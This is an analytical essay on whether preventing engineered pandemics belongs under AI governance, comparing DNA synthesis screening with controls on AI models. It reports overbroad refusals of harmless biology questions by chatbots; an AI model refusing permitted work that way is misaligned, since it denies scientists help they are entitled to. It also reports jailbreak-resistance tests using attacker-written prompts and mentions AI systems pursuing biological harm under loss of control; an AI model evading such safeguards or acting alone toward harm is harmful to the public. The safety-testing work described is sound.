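# Should biosecurity come under AI governance? Where the risk comes from and where it is cheapest to reduce

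## What is being decided

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand biological catastrophe, deliberate or accidental. AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and company practices that control how people build, release and use AI systems. The two fields overlap on engineered pandemics, which are caused by pathogens that people built or altered. Chatbots now answer hard questions about laboratory work, and other AI models generate designs for new proteins and genomes. Some researchers have concluded that preventing engineered pandemics is now largely a job for those who govern AI. Others would leave it to the biologists, laboratory regulators and public health agencies who were already responsible for it.

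### The open letter of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, four AI chief executives, Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic), signed the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter to US legislators. They asked Congress to make synthesis screening compulsory. Companies would have to check orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before making the material. Makers of the machines that produce DNA would have a similar duty. Suppliers would also keep records of orders and sequences so that investigators could trace a dangerous order that passed screening. Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily, and a White House policy of November 2026 binds only recipients of federal research money, as NTI's *New U.S.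 DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out.

The foundation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organized the letter with the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan one. The signatories, who seldom sign the same thing, include David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis; Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security; the former navy secretary Richard Danzig; and the chief executives of two DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of *AI Snake Oil* who expects much less of AI than Amodei does, also signed.

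Kapoor and Amodei could both sign because most of the argument has nothing to do with AI. The signatories note that scientists published methods for rebuilding viruses from DNA more than two decades ago, and that synthesis companies set up a consortium for voluntary safeguards in 2009. They say AI makes the matter urgent because models now beat PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedure, and the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of most hands may erode. They call the evidence on the present threat "genuinely mixed" and add that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

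The claim about virologists fits a result reported in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026). On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialized troubleshooting questions, the best model scored 43.8%, and virologists answering within their own areas scored 22.1%. The review also warns that a score on written questions does not establish that anyone could carry out an experiment from start to finish.

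The letter makes no requests about AI models, such as tests before release, licenses, or limits on who may use them. The heads of four AI developers partly attribute the threat to AI, but the rule they support would apply to DNA makers. *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei urge Congress to guard against AI-enabled bioweapons* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a threat that the executives' own technology helped create. It is fair to suspect the executives of directing regulation away from their own industry. DNA makers also signed the letter, which weakens that suspicion somewhat, although firms that already screen have an interest in a law that makes their rivals do it too. According to Quartz (2026), opponents of a mandate object that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that compliance could burden small companies.

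People could sign without believing that screening is enough. Christine Wormuth, who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, said she signed because digital ideas become physical when someone orders DNA. She wants screening to be one of several safeguards, along with managed access to risky tools.

### Money, expertise and authority

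Deciding whether biosecurity should come under AI governance means deciding who should pay for the work, whose expertise it needs, and which institution should have authority over it. These are separate questions, though it is easy to assume that answering one settles the other two.

A foundation with a budget for AI safety can pay for better screening software or a stockpile of respirators. It doesn't need to know how to make either, and the grant gives it no power over the firms that sell them. In the June letter, the AI executives similarly used their influence to support a measure that their own staff would neither design nor enforce.

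AI governance and biosecurity each need the other's expertise. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot would help an attacker needs virologists to write the questions and judge the answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* for federal action to build up capacity to test AI models on biological tasks. People who screen DNA orders, in turn, need to know what AI design software can now produce.

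The law determines who has authority over a tool, sometimes with unexpected results. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model that generates proteins, falls under the strictest tier of the European Union's AI Act for general-purpose models. If that reading is right, an AI regulator has authority over software whose users are mostly biologists. The regulator would still have to hire people who understand proteins, and it would remain undecided who should pay for protection against the risks that regulation fails to prevent.

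### The pathway from intent to harm

An engineered pandemic results from a chain of steps called the causal pathway. The table outlines these steps for a deliberate attack. An accident would start at the laboratory work step, with researchers who meant no harm.

| Step | Where AI might help an attacker | Levers that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: someone decides to cause harm | Little direct help | Almost none; order records may deter some people |
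| Planning and design | Finding and combining information, analyzing data, designing sequences | Controls on AI models |
| Obtaining material | Planning and organizing purchases | Synthesis screening; controls on laboratory stocks |
| Laboratory work | Troubleshooting, directing automated equipment | Controls on laboratory work; controls on AI models, in part |
| Release | Planning | Laboratory safety rules, for accidents |
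| Spread from person to person | None directly, though earlier design work could make spread worse | Physical defenses; early detection |
| Response by health services and governments | Little; AI may help the defenders more | Early detection, with vaccines and drugs |

A lever is an action that lowers the risk at one step, called its point of intervention. The levers fall into four groups. Controls on AI models include training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, withholding data on pathogens from training, and restricting who may use a model. Synthesis screening is the measure in the June letter. Controls on laboratory work cover which experiments may go ahead, who may handle dangerous stocks, and how safely they must work. Physical defenses, such as respirators, air cleaning, and germicidal light, block transmission whatever the pathogen. Early detection belongs in this group because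 it also works after release.

The better targets are chokepoints, which are steps that most routes to harm must pass through and that few suppliers or facilities control. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis in similar terms, because it turns a sequence into a physical molecule, however the sequence was designed. They also note that synthesis is spreading from specialized facilities to many commercial providers and benchtop machines.

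The value of a lever depends on four quantities. Coverage is the share of the total risk that passes through the lever's step, and effectiveness is the share of that risk the lever removes. Durability is how well the effect holds as AI and biotechnology improve. Marginal cost-effectiveness is the risk removed by the next dollar spent, which can be far less than the average so far if the cheap work is already done.

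An attacker must succeed at every step in the chain, so the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four steps and the attacker has a one in ten chance at each. One attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If AI doubles the chance at two of the steps, four in 10,000 succeed, even though the chance at any single step is still at most one in five. *The Case for ESM3* uses a similar argument from Sandberg and Nelson (2020), that making several steps somewhat easier in effect shortens the chain. It lists four of seven steps that ESM3 could ease, a count it describes as subjective. The multiplication also assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next, but a capable group will probably do better than average at all of them.

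### Chatbots, design tools and who uses them

Two kinds of AI are relevant to the pathway. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, explain, plan and troubleshoot in ordinary language. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological parts. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, drew this distinction early and linked each kind to a different danger. Language models mainly lower the barriers for people who lack skills, while design tools, combined with language models, could raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst that a biological agent could do. He also called universal screening of gene synthesis essential.

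Design tools have since moved from single proteins toward whole genomes. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. They add that no published study has yet taken a new human pathogen from AI design to experimental proof. They also cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Of the leading tools that its compilers rated potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, so regulating a few large AI companies would not cover them. The same problem arises with any open-weight model, because people can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision.

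The two kinds are becoming harder to separate because AI agents (language models that can plan and carry out tasks with other software) can now operate design tools for a user. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the leading AI developers, covers this combination. People may mean quite different things when they say that biological risk "runs through AI", and the paper's division of possible threats is a good guide to those meanings.

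They often mean that AI helps a novice. This help is measured as uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI than with ordinary sources such as the internet. So far, uplift looks much larger for tasks done on a computer than for laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a randomized study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though it led to modest gains in intermediate progress. In a 2026 study of computer tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The two studies measured different things, and the models in the laboratory study are now more than a year old.

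AI may instead help experts, who need no tutoring but could use it to work faster, try more approaches or design something that was previously impractical. Chan and colleagues expect states and similarly equipped groups to gain less in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but even a small gain for them could matter more in absolute terms. Insiders at legitimate laboratories are a separate concern because they can get around checks on identity and authorization. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or experts.

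In the remaining case, an AI system itself uses biology to do harm, possibly with no human attacker involved. The Frontier Model Forum lists agentic systems and loss of control alongside expert and non-expert actors, and expects future agents to run parts of biological workflows with little human involvement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expert views on loss of control in general range from considering it implausible to considering it likely enough to need attention now.

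These cases call for different controls. A chatbot's refusal may stop a novice but not a virologist. Screening DNA orders works the same way whoever designed the sequence, but a customer with a real laboratory and a good reputation will pass more easily. An AI system acting on its own would still need material and somewhere to work, perhaps a cloud laboratory that runs experiments on remote instruction, so screening would keep some value. But only the developer's controls could stop such a system from trying.

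### Two starting positions

Those who would put biosecurity under AI governance argue that AI is the part of the risk that is changing. It improves every few months, whereas pathogens, laboratories and people with bad intentions existed before it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that supposedly cannot be learned from text. Their counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. If they are right, the barrier to novices is lower than developers assume, and AI companies are the ones who can see a dangerous conversation as it happens. The Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* shows that biosecurity specialists can share much of this concern. It calls for governance to cover, at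 a minimum, AI that would greatly simplify bringing back dangerous extinct viruses or substantially help someone create new pathogens with pandemic potential.

One argument for keeping biosecurity separate from AI governance is that much of the risk does not depend on AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that even non-experts can already cause biological harm without AI, and that focusing on AI may draw effort away from basic gaps in oversight. An AI-generated design is a digital prediction, harmless until somebody makes it. Rules for risky experiments already exist, though CSET says they define which experiments are risky too vaguely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, better laboratory safety, cleaner indoor air and broad-spectrum antivirals would help against biological risks "whether AI-enabled or not".

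Part of the disagreement is empirical and concerns the AI-added share, the part of the total risk that would be absent if AI gave attackers no help. Brent and McKelvey would presumably put this share high and rising, while CSET stresses the rest of the risk. Both sides also tend to infer where to act from the size of the share, but the people who signed the June letter agreed on a measure without agreeing on the share.

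## Why AI's share of the risk does not show where to act

A pandemic can need several causes at once, so the shares of the risk attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%. If AI accounts for 80% of the risk, other causes can still account for more than 20%. AI's share alone therefore does not show that a funder who wants to prevent pandemics should work mostly on AI. Epidemiologists are familiar with the mistake of assuming that shares must add up to 100%, because diseases also tend to need several causes at once.

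### Overlapping causes

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, start with a light switch. Flipping the switch seems to be what turns on the light, but the light also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb. People single out the switch because it usually acts last. Rothman and Greenland define a cause of a case of disease as something without which the case would not have happened when it did, other things being equal. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together guarantee the disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. Removing any one component stops the set from producing disease. Most diseases have several sufficient causes with different components, so blocking one component usually prevents some cases but not others.

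Their example uses hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. The rate per 100,000 person-years is 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among people who only drink, 4 among people who only smoke, and 12 among people who do both. Suppose these differences are entirely causal. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk alcohol, their rate would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because some cases needed both causes and count toward both. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of such shares has "no upper limit".

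The AI-added share of the risk is what epidemiologists call an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not occur without a given cause. It could be 80% while 90% of the risk passes through ordered DNA. At least 70% of the risk would then involve both, since only 20% lies outside AI's contribution and only 10% outside ordered DNA. A good enough safeguard on either AI or DNA orders could remove that 70%.

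Scientists have made the pie mistake too. In the 1970s, a paper from the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures accounted for as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and replied that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland point out that this assumes every case has a single cause. The 40% may well have been too high, but the critics couldn't show that by subtraction. Anyone who argues that DNA orders can't matter much because AI already accounts for most of the risk makes the same mistake.

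A cause can account for 100% of a risk and still be the wrong place to act. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that can cause intellectual disability. Many people consider it purely genetic, yet doctors prevent the disability with a special diet.

What people see as the cause also depends on what varies around them. Rothman and Greenland borrow an example about yellow shanks, a trait that some strains of fowl develop if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, because only one strain gets it. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds white corn, will think the diet is the cause. Something similar may be happening with AI, which looks like the cause because its capabilities change every few months while the supply of DNA and the habits of laboratories change slowly. AI's rapid change is a good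 reason to expect the risk to change, but the components that change slowly are just as necessary to the attacks that use them.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes "causal pie weights" that make the shares sum to exactly 100%. But the weights belong to classes of sufficient causes, so attacks that needed both AI and ordered DNA would form their own class, and a funder still wouldn't know which of the two to act on. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, researchers often calculate attributable fractions just to summarize what they know about causes, with no intervention in mind. Much of the argument about AI's share likewise summarizes causes without considering an intervention.

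### Road safety without fewer crashes

Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, consider a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with 35 cases of disease, nearly all of them involving smoking, asbestos or both. Removing smoking alone would prevent 30 cases, and removing asbestos alone would prevent 25. These numbers assume complete removal. To choose between the two, a health official with money for one program would also need to know how much smoking or asbestos a real program would remove and what it would cost.

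William Haddon, a physician who became a leading US road-safety official, built a method around that practical problem. In the late 1960s, he argued in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* that preventing crashes was "far too narrow" an approach to preventing deaths. Seat belts do nothing about causes of crashes such as drunk driving and burst tires, yet he cited Swedish research in which belts that also held the upper body cut deaths among drivers and passengers by as much as 80%. Energy-absorbing steering columns reduced drivers' injuries and deaths by 70 to 80%, according to preliminary estimates. He still wanted work on drunk drivers and ambulances, because he did not want all the resources to go to one kind of measure.

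Haddon generalized the idea in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), where he distinguished studying the causes of harm from studying ways to reduce it. People once tried to control polio by closing swimming pools, which kept children away from the virus. Vaccination acts later in the causal sequence, after exposure, and works much better. Haddon wanted officials to rank countermeasures by their cost and their effect on the harm, regardless of where in the sequence each one acts. *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) describes his method as useful for almost any public health problem and notes that several different parties may be able to make the necessary change.

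### The arithmetic

For a lever against engineered pandemics, the calculation is:

risk removed = total risk × coverage × effectiveness

Dividing the result by the lever's cost makes it comparable with other levers. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic is 1 in 1,000 a year without AI and 5 in 1,000 with it. AI then adds 4 in 1,000, or 80% of the total risk. One lever acts on AI models and stops 30% of the risk AI adds. Another acts at a later step, which 90% of the total risk passes through, and stops 40% of the risk that reaches it.

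| Risk per 1,000 per year | AI lever | Later lever |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 30% | 40% |
| Risk removed | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Risk removed if AI gave attackers no help | 0 | 0.36 |

Although AI is responsible for four fifths of the risk, the later lever reduces risk more if both levers cost the same. If the AI lever costs half as much as the later one, it reduces risk more for the money. At that rate, spending the later lever's full cost on the AI lever would reduce risk by 2.4, if the AI lever could be extended that far. The two are equally cost-effective when the AI lever costs two thirds as much as the later one.

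In the calculation, the AI-added share is the coverage of all controls on AI combined, meaning the most risk they could remove together. Even perfect controls would leave the original risk of 1 in 1,000. A single control usually covers less, because one company's safeguards don't apply to another company's models.

The share that matters is the risk AI *adds*, which may be smaller than the share of attacks in which someone uses AI. *Sufficient component cause simulations* describes the equivalent problem in epidemiology. A patient may have more than one set of causes sufficient to produce a disease, so removing a cause that did produce it might not have prevented it. Similarly, an attacker may ask a chatbot for something that a textbook would have supplied just as well. The attacker is using AI, but a refusal would not prevent the attack.

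A small AI-added share is therefore a strong argument against relying on AI levers, but a large share is a much weaker argument for relying on them. With a share of 10%, the AI lever in the example would remove only 0.15 of the 5. Raising the share from 80% to 100%, with the total risk still at 5, would increase the risk it removes from 1.2 to 1.5, which is still less than the 1.8 removed by the later lever. Once the share is fairly high, disagreement about its exact size can change the result by a quarter at most, while uncertainty about effectiveness or cost could easily change it several times over.

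The bottom row of the table is perhaps the least intuitive. Without AI, the later lever would have removed only 0.36. AI made the lever five times as valuable by sending more risk through the step where the lever acts. So anyone who becomes convinced that AI has greatly increased the danger has a stronger reason to pay for later levers too. The chief executives who signed the June letter could cite AI as the reason for a rule about DNA without contradicting themselves.

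If their effects are independent, funding both levers removes about 2.57, less than the 3.0 you get by adding their separate effects, because some attacks would be stopped by either one. The AI lever leaves 3.8 of the original 5, and the later lever removes 36% of that (90% times 40%), or about 1.37. For a funder who has already paid for the later lever, adding the AI lever removes only about 0.77 more.

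### The cheapest cost avoider

Lawyers developed an older form of this argument about accidents. Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor and later a judge, proposed that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. In *Neologisms Revisited* (2005), he recalls an early footnote in which he questioned why everyone treats a collision between a car and a pedestrian as a cost of driving rather than of walking. The collision needed both, so causation alone can't determine who should have prevented it, for much the same reason that it can't divide cancers between smoking and alcohol.

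Calabresi's answer was to put the incentive on the "cheapest cost avoider". *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turned this into a test for courts, which *Guido Calabresi on Torts* (Pardolesi and Tassone, 2008) quotes in its survey of Italian cases. A judge has to find the party best placed both to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the comparison, without having to decide whether anyone should have avoided the particular accident. If nobody can tell which party is best placed, Calabresi would put the loss on whoever can best find out.

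In one of the Italian cases, a schoolgirl was severely injured when she fell against the glass wall of a gymnasium during an exercise. In 2003 a court in Venice held the education ministry liable. The girl's fall started the accident, but the school could have fitted unbreakable glass, and did so only afterwards. The judge reasoned that the party best able to control the risk and invest in precautions should bear the cost, and that this was not the victim.

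By the same reasoning, a company that sells DNA may be the right one to stop an attack planned with a chatbot's help, if it can do so more cheaply than the chatbot's developer. Calabresi regards the choice between ways of reducing accident costs as an empirical question.

Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, objects that this changes the subject. Courts used to ask whether one person should compensate another for a harm. Calabresi asked what society should do about accidents, and treated their costs as their most important feature. If we start instead from wrongs or violations of rights, it matters who did what. I think we can use Calabresi's reasoning about prevention without choosing between these views of law, but the objection limits what follows from it.

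Someone could agree that the later intervention is the most cost-effective and still hold that AI developers should pay for it because they raised the risk.

The rule is also limited because it suits precautions that substitute for each other, as Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) point out in *Least-Cost Avoidance*. If a diver and a swimmer are about to collide, only one needs to change course, and effort by both is wasteful. Other precautions are complements, meaning each works better when the other is in place, and it is a mistake to require them from only one party.

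Even when either party's precautions could replace the other's, the parties may not know which of them could act more cheaply. Precautions by either one make an accident, and therefore liability, less likely for both. Each is then tempted to rely on the other, and both do too little. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this the "tragedy of common safety". In their model, fines for breaking a rule of conduct work better than liability, because a fine applies whether or not an accident follows. The model assumes an ideal regulator and leaves out problems such as industry influence. Still, it fits AI developers and DNA makers fairly well. Neither group knows the other's costs in detail, and no company could pay for the damage of a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them only a weak incentive to take precautions.

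### Where the argument fails

The case for acting at a later step depends on that step still working. The fivefold gain in the example assumed that the later lever stops 40% of what reaches it, with or without AI. Suppose AI also helps attackers get past it, so that it stops only 10% of the AI-added risk it covers and still stops 40% of the rest. It then removes 0.36 from the AI-added risk and 0.36 from the rest, or 0.72 in total, and the AI lever removes more risk at equal cost. If AI let attackers skip the step, the lever would also cover less of the risk. The size of the AI-added share doesn't show how far either has happened to synthesis screening, which depends on the particular tools and screening systems.

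Attackers may also change route. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* describes a partial parallel in epidemiology, where a person can develop the same disease through any one of several sufficient causes. But attackers, unlike diseases or Haddon's road crashes, can choose their route in response to a safeguard. A person who fails to buy DNA from one supplier can try another, or look for a way to do without. If half of the risk that the later lever blocks comes back by another route, its 1.8 falls to 0.9, which is less than the AI lever's 1.2.

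That comparison would be fair only if the AI lever's figure also allowed for attackers switching routes. Someone refused by one chatbot can turn to another, or to an open-weight model. For every lever, the relevant figure is the risk that stays removed after attackers have adapted. Blocking one route can still be worthwhile if the alternatives are slower, more expensive or more likely to attract attention.

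The combined figure of 2.57 is based on the assumption that the levers' effects are independent. If both levers mainly stop unskilled attackers, then in the worst case the later lever would stop everyone the AI lever stops, and the pair would remove only 1.8. A funder who had already paid for the later lever would then gain nothing by adding the AI lever. If the levers stop entirely different people, the pair removes the full 3.0. It could remove more than 3.0 if the levers are complements, for example if controls on AI deny attackers the help they would need to get past the later step. Two levers that look like alternatives when compared one at a time may therefore be worth funding together.

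Finally, the good later levers may already be in full use. The formula gives a lever's total effect, but a funder pays for the additional effect. Once the later lever in the example is in place, 3.2 of the risk remains. If more money can't extend or improve that lever, the AI lever is the best purchase left because it removes another 0.77, even though it was the worse choice in the original comparison. The same is true when a later lever hasn't been put into practice and the funder can't change that, or when the obstacle is a missing law that no grant can replace. AI levers can have the same problem if developers have already adopted the cheap safeguards and the remaining ones are expensive.

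### Four questions for every lever

Haddon presented his scheme as an aid to judgment rather than a formula for particular cases, and the arithmetic above needs the same caution, since nobody can measure most of its inputs precisely. It does show which facts would change the decision. They are the answers to four questions:

1. What is the lever's coverage? A check on customers' identities may cover many deliberate attacks but little of the risk from accidents in legitimate laboratories.

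2. How effective is the lever once attackers have adapted? The answer also depends on the people it protects. Haddon found that measures requiring continued cooperation from the public generally work less well than measures requiring none. A respirator protects people who wear it properly, while clean air protects everyone in the room.

3. What does the next dollar buy? The cost should include burdens on other people, such as delays to legitimate research, as well as the funder's own spending. Calabresi counted the cost of avoiding accidents for the same reason.

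4. How durable is the effect? Suppose the later lever in the example stops 40% of the risk it covers for three years and only 10% for the next seven, while the AI lever holds at 30% throughout. Over ten years, with the underlying risk unchanged, the later lever lowers the expected number of pandemics by about 8.6 per 1,000 and the AI lever by 12. The ranking reverses, provided the AI lever really does hold for ten years, through many generations of models and the release of open-weight ones.

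## Assessing controls on AI models

AI developers can make their models less useful to an attacker by training them to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, reserving the strongest biological capabilities for vetted users, leaving hazardous data out of training, and restricting biological design tools. Tests before release help developers decide which of these controls to apply to a model. Together, the controls can remove at most the risk that AI adds.

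Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives figures for calculating that share for one kind of attack, an epidemic started by an individual or a very small group. Suppose AI enabled another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. Righetti's central estimate is that, without added safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. AI would then account for 85% of the total. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, which put the share at 83%.

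These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher one runs from 0.15% to 13%. They also apply to a threshold that AI may not have crossed, judging by the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models. They exclude states and accidents, so AI's share of the risk from all engineered pandemics could be much smaller.

### Refusals and misuse classifiers

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Misuse classifiers are separate programs that check a conversation and can block an answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's most capable public model, a fast classifier flags conversations about sensitive biology, and a slower reasoning model judges whether the answer is too risky to show. OpenAI may then review an account that keeps triggering these checks, and restrict or ban it.

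OpenAI doesn't rely on any single layer of safeguards. It reasons that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one harmful answer matters less than many. In a test by SecureBio, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the failures were random, an attacker who needed help with five different problems and asked about each once would have about a 1 in 6,800 chance of getting all five answers.

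But failures aren't random, because a method that defeats the safeguards once may work again on other requests. OpenAI thinks such methods probably exist for any model of this kind. However, SecureBio points out that the answers a model does give vary a lot in how risky they are, so 17.1% is not the rate of dangerous help.

Another OpenAI test shows what can happen once attackers adapt. It used a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to defeat earlier OpenAI models, and it left out the classifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8% of the prompts about high-risk biology, while Astra resisted 97.3%. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes the improvement more convincing. Still, the prompts were written to defeat Astra's predecessors, so the score doesn't show how well Astra would resist attacks aimed at it. The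 cheaper GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI also treats as a high biological risk, resisted 73.8%, so resistance varies even among one company's models.

The developer has to do this work and pay for most of it. One part of OpenAI's automated search for weaknesses in Astra's cyber and biological safeguards took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, excluding the attacking models. The same monitoring system also covers cyberattacks, so only part of its cost is for biosecurity.

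Controls on AI models can also keep scientists from getting answers to harmless questions. Astra answered 95.3% of the harmless requests in SecureBio's test, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's general-use model, Claude Fable 5, redirects certain sensitive questions to a weaker model, according to HLTH (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. Developers can make such restrictions less frequent. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that a classifier update in August 2026 cut these redirections in biology by roughly 85%, although that figure doesn't show whether the classifier also began to miss dangerous requests more often.

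### Vetted access

A developer can set a stricter limit for the public if legitimate researchers can get access to the restricted capabilities another way. Anthropic does this by releasing one model in two forms. Fable 5 blocks high-risk biology tasks, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and was first released to a small number of trusted partners. Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have the same arrangement, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1's safeguards as designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

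OpenAI admits organizations to its biology program after checking the institution and the intended use. It continues to monitor them and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's plan for using AI in biological defense, also reserves the company's ability to narrow or revoke access, which no developer can do once a model's parameters are public.

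Vetting limits how much help with planning and laboratory work people without credentials can get from a model. It does little to stop an insider at an approved laboratory. Developers need staff to judge applications, and institutions have to document their work and supervise their users. The burden is probably greatest for scientists without a well-known employer, since OpenAI's biology program is for organizations and Anthropic's verification program for life scientists is, according to IntuitionLabs, by invitation only.

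### Limits on training data

Leaving data out of training may prevent a model from acquiring a capability, whereas refusal training hides it. That makes data limits attractive for open-weight models, which their developers can't supervise. These limits require action from the laboratories and databases that hold the data, as well as from developers. In early 2026, the Center for Health Security published two papers on governing biological data, one of them about sorting the data by risk.

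In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange said that scientists prepared the general genome model Evo 2 to write viral genomes by training it further on about 15,000 existing ones. If a model needs such specialized data, withholding the data should make dangerous designs harder to produce. But anyone who has both the model and the data can add the training later.

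Users can also supply data with a request. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra received 5,000 measured examples of a virus shell used in gene therapy and predicted how well other variants would assemble. Its predictions correlated with the laboratory results at 0.53, compared with 0.29 for a simple baseline built on an open-weight protein model. The task is harmless, but the result shows that a general model can use data it receives after training.

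Limits on training data also hinder legitimate science more than refusals do. A developer can exempt a vetted vaccine researcher from a classifier, but the exemption doesn't help if the model was never trained on the subject. The case for limits is therefore stronger for a narrow set of data on the most dangerous pathogens than for virology in general.

### Safeguards on biological design tools

Most of these methods work better for chatbots than for biological design tools. Chatbot users often explain what they want, while someone using a protein model may enter only a sequence, on their own computer, where the developer never sees it. Many developers of design tools are academic groups with no staff to vet or monitor users.

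A group developing a biological AI tool can offer it through a website instead of releasing it, check who uses it, or leave sensitive data out. It could also mark the tool's designs so that DNA suppliers recognize them. These measures mostly come too late for tools already released, which include most of the leading ones that reviewers rated potentially dangerous. The European Union's AI law may not cover many of these tools either. The Center for Health Security argued in November 2025 that biological AI was escaping the law.

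Keeping a biological AI model private may also protect less than it used to. SecureBio tested whether AI agents could rebuild such models from the papers describing them. A version of Astra that does not refuse requests reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A group that publishes its methods but withholds its model may therefore depend on OpenAI's safeguards as well as its own.

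### Capability thresholds and the models of 2026

Testing a model before release determines which safeguards the developer applies, and possibly whether the developer releases the model, but removes no risk by itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections.

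OpenAI and Anthropic each use two main levels for biology. OpenAI rates a model High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or if it could complete the whole process without human intervention. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's rules, describes the first level, CB-1, as significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, which is close to OpenAI's High. Anthropic's second level, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

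| Model | Developer's judgment on biology | Access and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 probably reached | Real-time classifiers, controlled exemptions, protection against theft of the model |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Fable 5 public with biology limits; Mythos 5 for trusted partners |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Same division |
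| GPT-6 Astra | High, not Critical | Refusals, classifiers and account bans; wider access for vetted organizations |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | High | The safeguards of the GPT-5.6 models |

The lower level no longer distinguishes much between models, since every model in the table has reached it or receives the same treatment as a precaution. It is also getting harder to judge whether models have reached the higher level. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* calls the finding that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2 a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It adds that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

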